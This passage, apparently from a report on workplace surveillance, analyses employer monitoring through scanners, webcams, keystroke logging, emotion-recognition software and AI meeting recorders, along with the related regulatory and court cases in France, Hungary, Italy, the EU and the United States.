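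A higher threshold avoids many of these false alarms but makes the measure easier to evade. With a 10-minute threshold, a worker can take five nine-minute breaks without being flagged, but an 11-minute wait for a mechanic still triggers a flag.

### Amazon's three indicators in France

Amazon France Logistique runs Amazon's large warehouses in France. Each worker carries a scanner that identifies her, gives her instructions and reads barcodes. The CNIL began investigating after press reports about the warehouses, and employees also complained to it. In November 2019, it inspected the company's offices and two warehouses, at Lauwin-Planque and Montélimar, which had 2,714 employees and more than 3,000 temporary workers. Across France, the company had 6,200 employees and 21,000 temporary workers that year.

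The system tracked most closely what Amazon called direct tasks, which were receiving, storing, picking and packing items. Other work, such as moving bins or training new colleagues, left fewer traces. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes three indicators that became the centre of the case:

- **"Stow machine gun"** recorded an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. It applied only to storing items.
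- **"Idle time"** recorded any period of ten minutes or more in which the scanner was inactive.
- **"Latency under ten minutes"** recorded interruptions of between one and ten minutes. Amazon used it at the start and end of shifts and around breaks, according to Wolters Kluwer.

All three are simple rules and not AI. A worker could get one flag for going too fast and another for stopping.

Supervisors' dashboards showed an employee's idle time as a blue bar, along with her latest error, the time of each scan and the number of items she had scanned in the past hour. The company tracked 43 indicators for quality alone and kept the data for 31 days. For example, a worker who scans 100 items an hour for seven hours a day, 20 days a month, would generate 14,000 time-stamped records.

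Amazon sent a worker an "awareness letter" if she had too much idle time or if her weekly performance fell by more than 10% from the week before. The letter was meant to open a discussion of whether she needed retraining, but disciplinary sanctions sometimes followed. Because each week was compared with the last, a worker could also get a letter for returning to her usual pace after a good week. If she usually handles 100 items an hour and reaches 112 one week, going back to 100 the next is a drop of nearly 11%.

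### The CNIL's €32 million fine

On 27 December 2023 the CNIL fined the company €32 million. The regulator accepted that Amazon needed the scanners and had to follow the handling of goods closely. It objected to the three indicators because workers might have to justify every interruption, however brief, and because Amazon already had plenty of other real-time data for managing quality and safety. It concluded that the company's legitimate interests, the legal basis Amazon relied on, could not justify the indicators.

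The CNIL also found that Amazon had breached the GDPR's data minimisation principle, which limits personal data to what an organisation needs for its purposes. Supervisors can use live data to help struggling workers or move them to other tasks. The CNIL thought that totals for each employee over a period such as a week would be enough for evaluation, training and planning, but Amazon kept every detail for a month.

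In setting the amount, the regulator took into account that the system affected several thousand people and put them under continuous pressure. It also found that this close monitoring had contributed directly to Amazon's profits and given it an advantage over competitors.

Amazon called the CNIL's conclusions "factually incorrect" and said warehouse management systems were standard in the industry. It said the "stow machine gun" indicator protected workers and customers, because someone who stores items too quickly may skip an inspection or bend badly. It said tracking idle time helped teams find faults that could threaten operations or safety. Amazon had also told the CNIL that supervisors couldn't check in person whether thousands of people were at their stations.

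The defence of the first indicator is fairly persuasive, since a warning about rushing doesn't push anyone to work faster. The defence of idle time as a way to detect faults is weaker. A broken conveyor would stop scans on several scanners at once, so Amazon could detect it from totals for each work area without identifying anyone. Amazon would need to identify individuals to find a worker who required help, but the same data would also show who was resting.

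Amazon nevertheless promised to drop the "stow machine gun" indicator and to raise the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30. During the proceedings, it also offered to keep the data for seven days instead of 31. The CNIL still penalized Amazon because none of these changes were in place at the time of the inspections.

### What survived the appeal

Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. On 23 December 2025 the court annulled part of the CNIL's decision and reduced the fine to €15 million, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a digest of national rulings.

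| CNIL's finding in 2023 | Outcome in 2025 |
|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" was unlawful | Fell |
| "Idle time" was unlawful | Fell |
| "Latency under ten minutes" was unlawful | Fell |
| Keeping all the indicators for 31 days was excessive | Stood |
| Amazon had not properly informed temporary workers before April 2020 | Stood; Amazon did not contest it |
| Amazon had not properly informed people about video surveillance | Stood; Amazon did not contest it |
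| Access to the video software was not secure enough | Stood; Amazon did not contest it |

According to the trade news site PPC Land, the judges found that "stow machine gun" identified handling errors and did not dictate how fast anyone worked. Idle time counted only after more than ten consecutive minutes and did not govern the breaks workers get by law. Latency covered only the moments just before and after scheduled breaks. The court therefore held that all three indicators were proportionate to Amazon's legitimate interests.

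The CNIL and the court looked at the same thresholds, but the CNIL emphasised how workers feel when they may have to explain themselves at any moment, while the court emphasised how narrow each rule was. The court's approach gives employers clearer guidance because they can check one rule at a time. But workers experience the rules together, and several narrow rules can cover most of a shift.

The judges agreed with the regulator that Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep each indicator for 31 days to reassign, advise and evaluate staff or to plan their work. They called the breach "serious negligence", given how much data the company had stored. This part of the ruling may matter to workers because a flag deleted after a shift can't easily support a disciplinary case three weeks later. The court did not set a maximum retention period for all employers.

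Under the ruling, Amazon no longer has to keep its promises about the first two indicators. The ruling doesn't bind regulators in other countries, and the judges declined to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which could have settled the question for all member states.

### Webcams at home

Some employers have used webcams to watch remote workers at their desks. The pictures also show the workers' homes, as exam recordings do, but they cover a whole working day.

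Glennis Von Sander-Timinski of New Jersey sued Sutherland Healthcare Solutions after it dismissed her on 8 September 2026. Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026) sets out her allegations. She had worked remotely since 2018 and received good reviews. In August the company told her that software called Sentinel AI would photograph her through her webcam about every three minutes, or roughly 160 times a day. She has lupus, an autoimmune disease, and feared that the pressure would cause a flare-up.

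Her doctor asked the company to make the monitoring intermittent or less frequent. By her account, the company said she had to accept the software, come to the workplace every day or lose her job. The round trip would have taken six hours.

No court has ruled on these allegations. Her lawyers argue that the company failed to offer the reasonable accommodation that New Jersey's discrimination law requires. Even if she wins on that ground, the decision may not help a healthy colleague who objects to the photographs.

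Taking a picture every three minutes is less intrusive than recording continuous video, but it would still produce 160 pictures of a person at home in an eight-hour day, or 36,800 over 230 working days. Software can check the pictures for her face, but it can't determine why she is absent. If she were away from her desk for a total of 20 minutes a day, she would be missing from about seven of that day's pictures, whether she was making coffee or taking medicine.

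In 2022 a Dutch court decided a simpler case that involved no AI. The American software company Chetu had told a telemarketer in the Netherlands to share his screen and leave his webcam on all working day as part of a corrective programme. He shared his screen but refused to leave the webcam on, saying that nine hours on camera invaded his privacy. Chetu dismissed him for insubordination and refusing to work.

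The District Court of Zeeland-West-Brabant ruled on 28 September 2022 that Chetu's dismissal of the worker was invalid. It relied on the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and treated filming a worker all day as a serious intrusion for which Chetu had no adequate reason. The company had to pay him about €75,000, including unpaid wages and compensation.

Colleagues in an office could also see the man all day, as employers could point out, but they have their own work to do and look up only occasionally, while he can't tell when someone is watching through the camera. His employer could already follow his work on the shared screen, so the video added little beyond a view of his face and his home.

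The two workers made similar objections under very different laws. The Dutch judge could ask directly whether the camera was justified, but Von Sander-Timinski's claim, as reported, depends on her illness.

### Cameras over tills and in vans

French employers also face limits on filming staff. CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) reports that the regulator sanctioned 16 organisations in 2025 for breaking the rules on video surveillance of employees. CNIL considers it a breach to film staff continuously, for example at a till or in an office, unless there are exceptional circumstances such as a particular problem with theft. Hidden cameras also require exceptional circumstances, and the employer must balance the protection of people and property against employees' privacy.

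The fines for such cases are probably small. The CNIL imposed almost €487 million in fines in 2025, but €475 million of that came from two fines over cookies (files that track people's browsing). The other 76 fines, for all kinds of breaches, totalled less than €12 million.

Most of the year's sanctions, 67 of 83, went through a simplified procedure, under which the CNIL can fine an organisation at most €20,000 and can't name it. The CNIL imposed 38 more sanctions this way between June and October 2026, mainly over cookies, security, marketing and failure to cooperate. The procedure lets the regulator handle more cases, but a job applicant can't find out that the employer has unlawfully filmed its staff.

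In 2021, Amazon began equipping American delivery vans with Netradyne cameras that use AI to analyse the video they record. Lenses face the road, the sides of the van and the driver. Neural networks check the footage for events such as missing a stop sign, driving too close to the car in front or looking down at a phone. When the software detects one, it can warn the driver aloud and upload the clip.

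Unlike Amazon's scanner rules in France, these camera systems infer behaviour from images, so they can fail in more ways. Drivers told Vice in 2021 that the cameras had flagged them for glancing at a side mirror or when another car cut in front of them. When a car cut in, the distance between the vehicles was too short, but the driver hadn't caused it. Some drivers said such events lowered their scores and could cost them bonuses. Vice also reported that drivers had to sign a form consenting to biometric data collection or lose their work, which in Europe would make the consent very doubtful.

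The safety argument for monitoring is stronger in a van than at a desk, because a distracted driver can kill someone. Amazon said accidents had fallen by 48% since it introduced the cameras. Other changes could have contributed to the fall, so a comparison with similar vans without cameras would be better evidence. Even if the cameras caused the entire fall, an alert that only the driver hears might prevent many of the same crashes without giving her employer a score.

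The cameras have also led to lawsuits under BIPA, the Illinois biometrics law. In 2022 a federal judge let a truck driver pursue his allegation that Samsara, another camera maker, had scanned drivers' faces without written consent.

### Keystrokes in the office

In December 2024 the CNIL also fined a property company €40,000 over software that recorded employees as inactive when they did not type or move the mouse for a set period of three to 15 minutes. The company could deduct this time from employees' pay unless they justified it or made up the time. The software also took regular screenshots on some computers, and a camera continuously filmed staff with sound.

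The regulator pointed out that employees may be working when they are not using a computer, for example in a meeting or on the phone. The software therefore did not reliably measure working time, even though it could measure keyboard use exactly. Amazon's case is different because storing and picking items requires frequent scans, so ten minutes without one is fairly good evidence that the task has stopped, though not of why. Many office jobs include long stretches without typing, so an employer that cites the Conseil d'État's ruling to defend office software would have to explain why a pause in typing is similarly good evidence that work has stopped.

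Companies may also want keystrokes to train AI, not only to supervise workers. In 2026 Meta planned to collect employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI systems to use computers. An AI agent has to learn small routines, such as choosing from a menu or switching between programs, and recordings of skilled people doing this are useful examples. Employees objected, and Meta reduced the collection.

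For this purpose, the company doesn't need to know how productive anyone is. It could remove names and discard the recordings of people who refuse. But an idle timer uses the same raw log, which may contain private messages or passwords. Staff can't tell from the recording software which purpose it serves, so they have to trust the company's promises about access and later use.

In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company over layoffs. They allege that Meta used AI systems and keystroke monitoring to target people on medical or parental leave, and that the layoffs disproportionately affected workers with disabilities (Mion, 2026, *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*). These allegations don't establish that the recordings Meta wanted for training AI played any part in choosing whom to dismiss.

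A system could disadvantage people on leave without anyone intending it. Suppose a program ranks staff by average active hours per week over the past 26 weeks. Two employees each record 30 active hours in every week they work, but one of them has taken 12 weeks of parental leave. If the program divides by all 26 weeks, her average is

(14 × 30) / 26 ≈ 16.2 hours

which is 46% below her colleague's. Dividing by the 14 weeks she worked would put them level. Removing a column that records leave from the data wouldn't correct the error, because the missing keystrokes already reveal the absence.

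This mechanism is possible, but it doesn't show what Meta did. The employees' case would be stronger with records of the data used to choose whom to lay off and a comparison of layoff rates between people who took leave and colleagues in similar jobs. A higher rate among those who took leave wouldn't by itself show that software was responsible, because managers can also undervalue people who are away.

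## Inferring emotion and stress from faces, voices and messages

Some employers use software to infer how people feel, as some Chinese schools have done in class. The best-documented workplace cases involve a bank's call centre, video job interviews and a plug-in for office chat.

### Three routes to an emotion label

Developers train emotion-recognition software on examples that people have labelled, much as they do attention-scoring software. EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024) lists video, audio and text among the inputs such software can use.

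For faces, the software locates landmarks such as the eyebrows and the corners of the mouth, as face recognition does, but then measures how they move. Researchers number these movements, such as lowering the brows or raising the corners of the lips, in a scheme called the Facial Action Coding System. A trained model turns the combination of movements into a label such as "angry".

Software that infers emotion from voices uses features such as pitch, loudness, speed and pauses. A vowel is a sound wave that repeats almost exactly, so software can find the pitch from the length of one repeat. If the wave repeats every 5 milliseconds, the pitch is 1/0.005 = 200 hertz. A model may learn to associate a higher, louder voice with anger, but people also raise their voices when a phone connection is bad. EPIC cites a 2019 ProPublica test in which an aggression detector sold to American schools reacted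 to cheering, loud laughter and coughing.

The third method infers emotion from the meaning of text. A simple program counts words from a list, such as "exhausted" or "deadline". A language model processes the whole message, so it can learn that "this spreadsheet is killing me" is usually a joke. Neither can determine whether a worker who writes "all fine here" is really fine.

Whichever route they use, many models end with the same calculation. The model gives each label a raw score z and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

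pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If anger scores 2, sadness 1 and happiness 0, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. The 67% measures anger only against the other labels on the list, so it doesn't mean that two in three people who look like this are angry. If the developer left "concentrating" off the list, a worker who is concentrating will still get one of the other labels.

### How often angry people scowl

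Much of this technology relies on the idea that each basic emotion has its own facial expression. The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that people everywhere recognise the expressions of about six emotions. According to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*, adults correctly name the emotion in a standard set of photographs about 80% of the time. But recognising the intended emotion in a photograph is easier than working out what a colleague feels.

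*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence on how reliably the expected facial expression appears when someone feels anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise, and how specific each expression is to its emotion. It cites an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which the expected expression appeared in 19% of emotional events on average, ranging from 15% to 25% depending on the emotion. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but usually they do something else with their faces.

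Estimates of how often people scowl when angry vary with the method of counting. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the review's lead author, put the figure at about 25% in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019). Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives about 35%, which includes partial scowls. At either rate, software that looks for scowls would miss most anger.

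Specificity matters more to a worker whom the software flags, and researchers know less about it. Barrett and colleagues found that most studies didn't report how often people make the expected face without feeling the emotion. People also scowl when they concentrate, for example. Suppose workers are angry in 5% of video clips, and scowl in 35% of those clips and 10% of the others. The chance that a scowling worker is angry is then

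(0.05 × 0.35) / (0.05 × 0.35 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.16

About five in six "angry" labels would be false alarms, even if the software detected scowls perfectly. The 5% and 10% are assumptions, but a company selling such a system should be able to replace them with measurements.

When researchers ask people to pose an emotion, their faces match the stereotypical expression more closely than they do in real emotional episodes, so a model trained on posed pictures may do well in tests and badly in an office. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found only moderate reliability and specificity even in actors' portrayals of emotional scenes, well below what an observer would need to infer an emotion confidently.

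### Context and combined signals

Defenders of emotion recognition reply that a system can combine the face with the voice, the words and the situation. This can help, up to a point. Suppose workers raise their voices in 50% of angry clips and 10% of the others, whether or not they scowl. The chance that a scowling worker is angry then rises from 16% to about 48% if the worker also raises their voice.

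In a 2021 *Nature* study, Alan Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to analyse about six million videos from 144 countries. They found that sixteen kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar contexts, such as weddings or fireworks, across the world. This is evidence against the view that expressions are mostly local custom. But the network was trained on labels from English-speaking raters in India, and the study didn't measure what the people in the videos felt.

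Barrett and colleagues accept part of the defence. They think facial movements can be meaningful, and they recommend studying individuals across many situations with video, body sensors and people's own reports of how they feel. An employer who followed this advice to improve accuracy would have to increase surveillance and collect far more data about each worker. To judge whether a worker's scowl means anger, the system might need data on what she was reading, who had just spoken to her and how she usually looks.

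Context also doesn't remove bias. EPIC reports that emotion software links Black people's faces to negative emotions more often than white people's, even when their expressions are identical. This concern is based partly on Lauren Rhue's 2018 study of about 400 photographs of professional basketball players. Software from the Chinese company Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players, even after Rhue accounted for how much they smiled. Microsoft's software rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. These products are now old, so the results don't establish how current ones perform. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw emotion labels from its face analysis service, partly because scientists didn't agree on what emotions are.

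### Harm from wrong and right labels

Like the flag on the pregnant warehouse worker, emotion labels can do harm whether or not they are right. A grieving call handler may lose a bonus if software labels her "disengaged". If the software correctly detects grief, her manager learns something she had decided not to tell him.

A wrong label can also affect how colleagues see someone. In *Facial Expressions and Emotion Labels Are Separate Initiators of Trait Inferences*, people who labelled scowling faces as angry rated them as more threatening and less honest than people who labelled them as disgusted. The effects were small, with the label accounting for about 3% of the variation in threat ratings and under 1% in honesty ratings. The participants were also judging strangers' faces without seeing a computer's label. A manager who sees the same label every week might be influenced more, or might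 learn to ignore it.

Workers may also start faking expressions for the software, and they have a reason to do so where its scores affect their pay. The Irish Times reports that the office company WeWork once developed a prototype that tracked moods with cameras and gave a high score to an uncomfortable smile.

### Budapest Bank's call recordings

In February 2022, Hungary's data protection authority ruled on Budapest Bank's use of voice analysis on customer service calls. The bank recorded every call, and software analysed the new recordings each night. According to the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the software searched for keywords, estimated callers' emotional state and ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees used the ranking to decide whom to call back. The software kept the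 results with each recording for 45 days.

Each recording also contained an employee's voice. The bank used the analysis to rate its call handlers' work, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*. Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) reports that the authority criticised the bank for measuring their performance this way without a system of protections. The authority held that the bank should properly inform staff and limit the use of their data to what was necessary.

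The bank's privacy notice mentioned quality assurance and preventing complaints, but not voice analysis. The bank said that describing the software would have made the introduction to each call too long. Callers also had no way to object.

In its impact assessment, the bank acknowledged a high risk but offered no real measures to reduce it. It also said that it made no automated decisions, because a person reviewed the list before anyone called a customer. The authority disagreed, since the ranking influenced that person. Lewis Silkin finds this questionable, because the GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers those based "solely" on automated processing. If other regulators took the Hungarian view, an employer couldn't avoid the rule just by having a manager look at an emotion score before acting on it.

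The software's weakness also counted against the bank. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* reports that the authority considered the software poor at predicting emotions. It is hard to argue that using a tool is necessary when it works poorly, even if the aim is worthwhile.

The authority fined the bank 250 million forints, roughly €650,000 to €700,000 depending on the exchange rate. It ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and to make the rest of the processing comply with the GDPR if it wanted to continue. CMS still lists the fine as Hungary's highest under the GDPR. The ruling doesn't outlaw all AI analysis of calls, but CMS interprets it as suggesting that only informed, freely given consent could justify similar processing. A bank could ask callers for consent at the start of a call, but an employee who handles calls all day would find it much harder to refuse.

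### HireVue and the CVS interviews

The American company HireVue sells software for video interviews, in which applicants record answers to set questions. In November 2019 EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. EPIC alleged that HireVue's use of facial analysis and secret algorithms to assess applicants was unfair and deceptive.

HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, though it continued to score what they said. It said that language analysis had improved and that the visual data added little to its predictions. The company had been selling the feature, so this is fairly good evidence that analysing faces wasn't very useful. But it was also under public pressure, and might have kept the feature if nobody had complained.

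In 2023 a job applicant, Brendan Baker, sued the pharmacy chain CVS in Massachusetts over a HireVue interview. He alleged that Affectiva software analysed his facial expressions and that the system used the results to judge qualities such as integrity. Massachusetts forbids employers to use lie detectors on applicants and requires them to state the ban on application forms. Baker argued that software that judges honesty from a face is a lie detector. In February 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, but Baker's claims remain allegations.

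His argument relies on a law that legislators wrote with polygraphs in mind, so it would probably not help an applicant whose interviewer measures enthusiasm rather than honesty.

### Myndoor's stress scores

The Italian start-up Myndoor sold a plug-in that estimates stress from messages on Slack and Microsoft Teams, two workplace chat programs. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, inspected the company in June 2025 because of press reports that public bodies were using the plug-in. The authority set out its findings in *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026). According to Myndoor, one body named in the reports had not bought the chat plug-in.

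An employer buys Myndoor's plug-in, but each worker decides whether to activate it. If she does, an AI model analyses the text of the messages she sends, estimates her stress and gives her suggestions. Myndoor said it deleted the text after each analysis. It acknowledged in its privacy notice that the messages could include special category data. This is almost unavoidable, since people mention illnesses and union meetings in chat.

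The employer couldn't see anyone's messages or scores. The Garante welcomed this design and compared the plug-in to a benefit such as health insurance, where the employer pays but doesn't learn which treatments staff claim for. It expressed no view on whether the scores were scientifically reliable.

The difficulty was an optional weekly report on the workforce's overall stress. Myndoor produced it only if at least ten workers were using the plug-in. On Teams the report covered the whole workforce, so a manager couldn't request one for a single department. The employer could view the report online but not download the data. Only one company received such a report. When its number of active users fell, the system stopped producing new reports and blocked access to the old ones.

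The Garante did not establish any violation. The one employer that received a report hadn't asked for names and had no other information that could identify people. But the authority couldn't rule out that a future customer would be able to identify them, so it warned Myndoor that supplying the reports was likely to break data protection law and the rules protecting workers' dignity. It told the company to prevent employers from learning this information even indirectly. Such warnings concern planned processing, and the Garante did not impose a fine.

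Italian law made the decision easier because it forbids employers, on pain of criminal penalties, to collect information that isn't relevant to the job. The Garante held that a worker's emotional state falls under this ban. Myndoor described its purpose as "preventive medicine, diagnosis and assistance", but that didn't help, because in Italian workplaces that role belongs to the occupational doctor, whom the law keeps separate from the employer.

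### How a ten-person average can expose someone

The Garante didn't publish a calculation, but it's easy to construct one. Suppose a weekly report gives the average stress score on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first week eleven people use the plug-in and the average is 40, so their scores add up to 440. In the second week Anna is on holiday. The other ten average 36, which makes 360. If their scores haven't changed, Anna's score in the first week was

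(11 × 40) − (10 × 36) = 80

Both reports meet the ten-person minimum. The manager only has to know who uses the plug-in, which he might learn from office conversation, and who was away, which is in the holiday calendar.

In practice the others' scores will change a little, so the manager can't calculate Anna's score exactly. But if their average in the first week was between 34 and 38, hers was between 60 and 100, and he can still tell that she was much more stressed than her colleagues.

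A larger group gives better protection. With 101 users averaging 40, Anna's absence would lower the average by only 0.4 points, which ordinary weekly changes would probably hide. But size doesn't help if everyone has similar stress levels. For example, a report that all ten users are highly stressed exposes each of them.

### The EU's ban and its exceptions

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, which bans inferring emotions at work and in education, has applied since 2 February 2025. The ban covers both selling and using systems for this purpose, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

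The Commission published guidelines on the ban two days after it took effect. As European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes, they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law with authority. The full text, European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, reads "workplace" broadly enough to include job applicants, contractors and volunteers. It gives many examples:

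| Use | Commission's reading |
|---|---|
| Tracking call centre workers' anger by webcam and voice | Banned |
| Tracking customers' anger by voice | Outside the ban |
| Emotion recognition in recruitment or probation | Banned |
| Inferring students' interest and attention | Banned |
| Tracking students' eyes in an online exam without inferring emotions | Outside the ban |
| Detecting a driver's fatigue to prevent accidents | Outside the ban |
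| Inferring emotions from the way someone types | Banned |

The first two rows would create a practical problem for a company like Budapest Bank. It could analyse a caller's anger without breaching this ban, but the employee's voice is in the same conversation, so the company would have to separate the speakers and infer only the customer's emotions. It would also still have to comply with the GDPR, which Budapest Bank failed to do.

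The European Commission treats emotion recognition as inference from biometric data. The AI Act defines such data more broadly than the GDPR does, because it includes data that can't be used to identify a person. A camera that labels an unnamed worker as bored may therefore fall outside the GDPR's strictest rules but still be illegal under the AI Act.

The Act doesn't count pain and fatigue as emotions, because they are physical states. It also doesn't ban software that records a smile, as long as nobody uses the smile to infer happiness. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* warns that developers could exploit this distinction by describing an emotion detector as a smile detector. The paper also points out that the Act doesn't specify whether stress is an emotion or a physical state. The guidelines indirectly treat it as an emotion, since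 they say general monitoring of stress at work isn't allowed.

The two exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers treatment with certified medical devices, and could cover a tool that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' feelings. It doesn't cover software that looks for burnout or depression among staff. The safety exception protects life and health but not property, so a shop can't rely on it to look for nervous employees who might be stealing. An employer could monitor stress in someone who works with dangerous machines or chemicals if that stress posed a specific danger, but couldn't then use the data to assess the person's performance.

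The guidelines also allow emotion recognition in personal training, such as practice calls, if the company doesn't share the results with human resources and they can't affect the person's job. Staff would have to trust the company to meet these conditions. Member states may adopt stricter rules to protect workers.

### Whether the ban covers text

Myndoor analysed the words people wrote, which are not biometric data. Under the guidelines, the ban doesn't cover systems that infer emotions without biometric data. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the same interpretation. Yet the Garante cited Article 5(1)(f) when explaining why employers must not receive Myndoor's results, and didn't discuss the biometric limit.

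The law's wording could support either position. Article 5(1)(f) refers to "AI systems to infer emotions" and doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission limits the ban to biometric data for consistency with the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, and the Act's preamble also mentions biometric data when it explains the risks. But legislators could have used the defined term in the ban and didn't. Workers also have much the same interest in keeping their stress private whether software detects it in their typing rhythm, which the guidelines cover, or in the sentences they type.

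The Myndoor decision is weak evidence that the AI Act's ban covers text. PPC Land (2026) lists the Act among the laws that the reports would probably violate, but the warning itself names only provisions of the GDPR and Italy's data protection code. The Garante cites the Act in its reasoning, but could have reached the same conclusion without it. The decision is stronger evidence that an Italian employer can't obtain such scores, whether or not the ban applies. In a country without a similar employment law, an employer could argue more plausibly that analysing the mood of office chat is legal, though it would still need a legal basis under the GDPR.

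### American law and the patents

The United States has no equivalent ban. The Irish Times reported in August 2026 that the FTC seemed most concerned about secrecy and a lack of proper testing, which would not rule out software that a company tests and tells people about. Some states regulate parts of the practice. In Illinois, before using AI to analyse video interviews, employers must tell applicants, explain how the AI works and get their consent.

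Companies already sell this technology for hiring. The same article mentions Imentiv AI, a Californian start-up that offers to read job candidates' emotions from their faces and voices. Under the Commission's interpretation, the EU ban would cover using such a product on applicants.

Microsoft has sought a patent for recording body language and expressions in meetings, Amazon for tracking emotions by voice, and Nvidia for inferring emotions from audio. In August 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that Meta had patented a wearable device that records the wearer's voice and surroundings to analyse their emotions.

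These patents show that the companies thought the ideas worth protecting, but not that any employer uses them. Most patents never become products, and companies sometimes file them mainly to block competitors. Jeffrey Stanton, who studies workplace monitoring at Syracuse University, is more concerned about what workers will accept. He thinks remote work during the pandemic made people more used to monitoring, and so more likely to agree to emotion tracking.

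## Microphones, voiceprints and AI meeting recorders

Budapest Bank used call recordings to estimate how people felt. AI notetakers, which are now much more common, record meetings to work out who said what. Employers and schools also use microphones to count polite phrases and detect fights.

### From sound to a named speaker

A microphone measures changes in air pressure thousands of times a second. To transcribe speech, software typically cuts the recording into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and calculates how much energy each slice contains at different frequencies. A neural network trained on recordings and their transcripts turns these measurements into words.

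The software then has to work out who said which words. It divides the recording into stretches of a second or two and, as in face recognition, a neural network converts each one into a list of numbers. The lists should be similar for the same person, whatever she is saying. A common measure of the similarity between two lists a and b is

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which has a maximum of 1. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. The lists (4, 3) and (3, 4) score 24/25, or 0.96, so the software would probably assign both stretches to one speaker. The lists (4, 3) and (−3, 4) score 0, which suggests two different people.

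An AI meeting recorder can tell speakers apart by converting each voice into a list of numbers, then label them "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" in the transcript. It doesn't need anyone's name to do this, and it can delete the lists when the meeting ends. If it instead stores a list under someone's name, it has made a voiceprint, a template of that person's voice. It can then recognise that person at the next meeting, including one where they expected to speak anonymously.

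An AI notetaker can add names to a transcript without making voiceprints, by copying the name of the account that the meeting platform identifies as speaking. When several people share a microphone in a conference room, this method fails and the software has to rely on their voices.

### When a voice becomes biometric data

Under the GDPR, a voiceprint is biometric data, like any other biometric template, but a voice recording generally isn't, just as an ordinary photograph isn't. The temporary lists that separate speakers are harder to classify, because they result from technical processing of a voice but an employer could argue that they distinguish people without identifying them. What someone says can also be special category data, for instance if she explains that she missed a deadline because of chemotherapy.

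BIPA, the Illinois biometrics law, covers voiceprints but doesn't define them. Natalie Delgado's lawsuit, *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, may clarify the term. In 2024 a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed part of her complaint and let the rest proceed. In 2026 the court refused to rule for Meta without a trial. According to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, it was still in dispute whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her.

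The law firm Barnes & Thornburg concludes in *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* that companies risk liability for processing voices in ways that could identify people, even if they never use the data to identify anyone. If other courts agree, a notetaker company that kept the lists of numbers representing speakers' voices could need written releases from everyone it recorded in Illinois, even if its transcripts labeled people only as "Speaker 1".

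### One invitation, many people recorded

The host usually switches on the notetaker, which starts working once people join. Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* explains that the form and timing of any notice vary, and that some products let every participant pause the transcription while others leave control to the host or subscriber.

A few users are enough to record a large share of a company's meetings. If one worker in 20 always brings a notetaker, and eight people attend a meeting, the chance that at least one of them brings it is

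1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 0.34

or about one in three, assuming that users are spread evenly among meetings.

Some products also spread by themselves. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) describes how Otter, once a user grants it access to her calendar, joins all her meetings, even ones she has declined. It then emails notes to the other attendees and prompts them to grant access too. If an administrator later revokes access, Otter keeps the data it has already captured.

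A participant who sees the notetaker can object or leave, but this is awkward for an employee whose manager switched it on, so staying in the meeting is poor evidence that she agreed. Notetakers are useful, especially for people who are deaf or who can't take notes while talking. But live captions would meet some of these needs without anyone keeping a recording or making a voiceprint.

### The lawsuits against Fireflies

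Katelin Cruz attended an online meeting of the organisation Western Illinois Dreamers on 18 November 2025. Someone used the organisation's account to switch on Fireflies, a notetaker that joins calls on Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet. A month later, Cruz sued the company behind it under BIPA in federal court.

In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI Corp* (2025), Cruz alleges that Fireflies made a voiceprint of her although she had no account and had never accepted its terms. She acknowledges that the software can announce its presence, but alleges that Fireflies never tells participants it is collecting biometric data, why, or for how long. She also alleges that the company has no public schedule for destroying voiceprints, which BIPA requires. In its privacy policy, Fireflies promises only to delete personal information when it is "no longer needed" or a user asks. Cruz wants to represent everyone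 in the same position whom Fireflies recorded in Illinois over five years, and seeks the usual BIPA damages.

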